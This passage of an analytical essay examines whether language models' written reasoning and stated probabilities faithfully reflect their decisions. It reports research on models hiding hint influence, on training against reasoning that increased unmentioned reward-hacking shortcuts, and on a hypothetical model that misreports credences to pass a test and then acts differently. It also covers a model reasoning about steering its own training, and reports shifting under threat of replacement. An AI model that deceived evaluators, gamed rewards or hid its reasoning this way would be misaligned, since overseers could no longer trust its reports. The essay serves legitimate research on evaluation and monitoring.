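Such biases vary widely between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 had no detectable gap.

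The conditional-independence test is badly suited to finding biases of this size. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of applicants the same probability of repaying, 60% of them do repay, and the model approves half. Half of the applicants have an attribute that raises their chance of approval by 3.7 points. Even if that attribute also raised the repayment rate by 10 points, the repayment rates of approved and rejected applicants would differ by only 0.37 points. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 550,000 applicants. If the attribute were unrelated to repayment, the test could not detect the bias with any number of applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues needed only 2,500 pairs because they changed the attribute themselves and looked directly at the decision.

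### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

In other experiments, the experimenter plants a cue by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the experimenter checks whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

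Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The share of switches in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. For DeepSeek R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that the new criterion for acknowledgement was broader.

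The criterion for classifying the reasoning makes a large difference. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning described the answer as depending on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
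|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

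The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but according to Claude they often didn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Whether this counts as omitting the cue depends on whether a reader needs to know that the cue affected the answer or only that the model noticed it.

Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since a model can change its answer between runs by chance. In another condition, Young reordered the options to put the target answer first, and only 186 answers, or 3%, switched to it. If chance produced 186 unacknowledged switches for each type of hint, the true rate of acknowledgement for the hint about an earlier conversation would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, still well below the rate for unauthorised access.

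Users often see only a model's final answer, which contains even less than its reasoning. By a rough count of keywords, the models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know about the hint's influence. However, the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so many of them may have replied with only a letter.

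Models also disclose some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Reasoning can also be misleading without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

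All of these experiments, like the hiring and lending studies, measure omissions from written reasoning, not from a credence. A cue can be missing from one and reflected in the other. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.2, but when told that a professor favours C, it raises this to 0.7 and chooses C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning. Its credence fully accounts for the choice. Another model might discuss the professor at length and choose C while still giving it a probability of 0.2. Low rates of acknowledgement are therefore a reason to run the conditional-independence test, but they don't predict its result.

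### Reports distorted by training

Developers train models partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If they penalise what a model writes about a behaviour, the model may stop writing about the behaviour but continue to do it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

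*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The frequency of these words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

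If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was getting slightly better.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function, an error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error makes these models' reasoning weaker evidence of what they intend, though it doesn't establish that they learned to hide anything.

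Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning could distort stated probabilities in a similar way. Suppose a developer penalises a medical model for alarming patients, and the model learns never to state a risk above 0.5. It states a risk of 0.5 for 1,000 patients. It believes that the risk is 0.5 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half, and both beliefs are accurate. It treats 60% of the first half and 90% of the second. Then 68% of the treated patients are ill, compared with 56% of the untreated, so the model fails the test.

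If the model instead learned to halve every probability it reports, the two groups would still get different reports, so the distortion would not make the model fail. An explicit threshold could reveal the distortion. If told to screen everyone with a risk of at least 40%, the model would screen patients whose risk it had reported as only 25%.

To show that training caused the distortion, the experimenter has to compare the model before and after training, as Google did by comparing runs with and without the penalty. If the reports differ but the decisions are much the same, training has mainly changed how the model reports. If both differ, training may have changed the belief itself.

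### Different reasoning in the two conversations

Averaging reports over several runs reduces random differences in reasoning, but the two prompts may also consistently lead a model to consider different evidence. For example, a model might examine the electrocardiogram in 90% of runs when asked for a diagnosis, but in only 20% when asked for a probability. Averaging the reported probabilities would not correct this, because the model would have left out the electrocardiogram in most of the runs being averaged.

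A search through the evidence would flag the electrocardiogram both here and in a case where a cue bypasses the report altogether. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can save the reasoning that each prompt produces, then ask for both a credence and a decision after each passage. If, after the diagnostic reasoning, the model's credences screen off its decisions from the electrocardiogram, the model can report what it acts on, but the original probability prompt didn't lead it to consider the same evidence. If the decisions still depend on the electrocardiogram once the credences are taken into account, the model's reports omit information it has just reasoned about.

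As a practical remedy, a user can ask for the probability after the model has worked through the decision, which takes almost no extra effort. The probability is then more likely to reflect what the model considered, although the model may adjust it to support a decision it has already made.

### Consistent misreporting

Suppose a model deliberately hides its credences. It correctly believes that 500 patients each have a 10% risk of illness and another 500 each have a 70% risk, but it reports 0.4 for all of them. During the test, it treats a random half of each group. Later, when it no longer has a reason to hide them, it treats 10% of the low-risk group and 90% of the high-risk group.

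| | Treated | Ill among treated | Ill among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Later | 500 | 320 (64%) | 80 (16%) |

The model passes the test perfectly, although it misstated its belief about every patient. Repeating the question would not reveal the misstatements, because the model treats each patient half of the time, as an agent that actually had a credence of 0.4 might.

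A pass achieved by pretending is less likely to hold when the stakes are higher, because pretending leads to extra errors. During the test, the model fails to treat 200 ill patients and treats 300 healthy ones, for a total of 500 errors per 1,000 patients. When it uses its private information, it makes only 260. If every error became 100 times as serious, the 240 extra errors would do 100 times as much harm, while the benefit of deceiving the experimenter might stay the same. A model that aims to avoid errors could therefore report and act consistently in a low-stakes simulation, then use its private information when a decision matters.

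Even without deception, a model that passes the test in one setting can fail it in another. A cue that the model omits from its reports might appear in 2% of the test patients, too few to affect the result, but in 46% of the patients at another hospital. Different stakes might also change which evidence the model examines. The experimenter should therefore test the model on the kinds of cases, actions and stakes for which people will rely on its reports.

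Unlike other reporting errors, deliberate misreporting depends on what the model stands to gain from the report. An experimenter can test for it by keeping the evidence the same and varying the consequences of the report. For example, the experimenter might tell the model in some conversations that the hospital will replace it with another system if it reports a risk above 0.5, and in others that nobody will act on the number. A difference in the average report would suggest that the model has some purpose besides describing the patient. It wouldn't prove intent, since a model that had only learned to avoid unwelcome numbers could respond in the same way. The method also fails if the model doesn't believe what the prompt says about the consequences.

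OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that, during training, one of its models sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In one group of examples, the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another. A forecast is a stated credence, so a model that reasons this way could choose a number for its effect on training instead of for its accuracy.

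### Asking models how they decide

Research from 2024 and 2025 suggests that models can describe their own decisions to some extent, but not reliably enough for asking them which evidence mattered to replace the tests.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. On simple tasks, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights for the options' features. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, and practice at reporting made their reports more accurate.

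In a more direct test, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model while it was running and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a method that misses most influences on a model cannot establish that a report is complete.

A model may also describe its aims correctly and fail to carry them out. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose batches of experiments in fields such as protein engineering. Another language model read the five models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs the researchers inferred from the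 chosen experiments.

The models' stated intentions were much less informative. They mentioned exploring new possibilities in 92% of their reasoning, but the strength of this intention did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were. Their choices clustered around experiments already listed in the prompt. Removing that list restored exploration, which supports Akke and colleagues' conclusion that the models were sincere but not competent at exploring. However, a phrase this common may be partly a habit of wording, and we would also expect no correlation if the stated intentions were empty talk.

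### What each use of a report requires

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the report. A doctor who only wants a forecast of a patient's chance of being ill needs to know whether the model's probabilities have been accurate and calibrated for similar patients. The forecast can be useful even if it doesn't affect the model's choice of treatment. If the model fails the conditional-independence test, the doctor may be able to improve the forecast by also asking the model for a decision. In the opening example, the doctor could replace 40% with 61% for patients the model would treat and 22% for those it wouldn't.

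A report used to explain a choice has to meet a much higher standard. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient any further questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may think that the questions would burden the patient. The developer could correct overconfidence by training the model to make better predictions, but this wouldn't help if the model were reluctant to burden the patient. To rely on the stated credence, the developer needs evidence that the credence screens off both the world state and the agent's other evidence from the choice, and that changing the underlying belief changes how many questions the agent asks. Passing the basic test only means that the data are consistent with this explanation, while failing it means that the explanation is incomplete, though the credence may still account for most of the choice.

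A credence can be used to predict a model's choices only if the choices shift with it and the same relationship holds for new cases and new decisions. Knowing what causes the choices isn't necessary. Economists call one form of this stability prize independence, which means that a person's belief about an event should not change with the rewards attached to it. The most relevant evidence is Smolin and Wilder's predictions across thresholds, costs and bets, which were accurate only for the most capable models. Passing the screening-off test doesn't show that a credence predicts choices, since a model that chooses by coin toss also passes. A small failure on the test may not matter, because a credence can omit some information about the patient and still predict most decisions.

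Reports can also serve as a baseline for judging lies. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes about a fact. It then gives the model a reason to say something false, and counts the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. This separates lying from being wrong, since a model that sincerely believes a falsehood can repeat it without lying. But as Smolin and Wilder note, this method assumes that the model has beliefs and that an evaluator can elicit them.

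Comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question is a reliable test for lying only if the neutral answer is stable and sincere. If a model has no settled view and says "true" 70% of the time and "false" 30% of the time, with or without pressure, two of its answers will contradict each other 42% of the time even though it never lies. Asking the neutral question several times would reveal this instability. A model might also give the same insincere answer in both situations, for example by saying that a product is safe while consistently avoiding it when choosing on a user's behalf. Comparing the two answers would not reveal this, so the evaluator would need to check that the neutral answer accounts for the model's choices in settings where the model has no obvious reason to mislead.

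However, the conditional-independence test would be nearly useless for many of the facts in such a benchmark. If a model gives a credence of 0.99 to each of 1,000 statements and 990 of them are true, the world state hardly varies. The conditional mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits even if the model's choices perfectly identified the ten false statements. A better check would be to give the model tasks that depend on a statement without mentioning it, as Slocum and colleagues did to test implanted beliefs.
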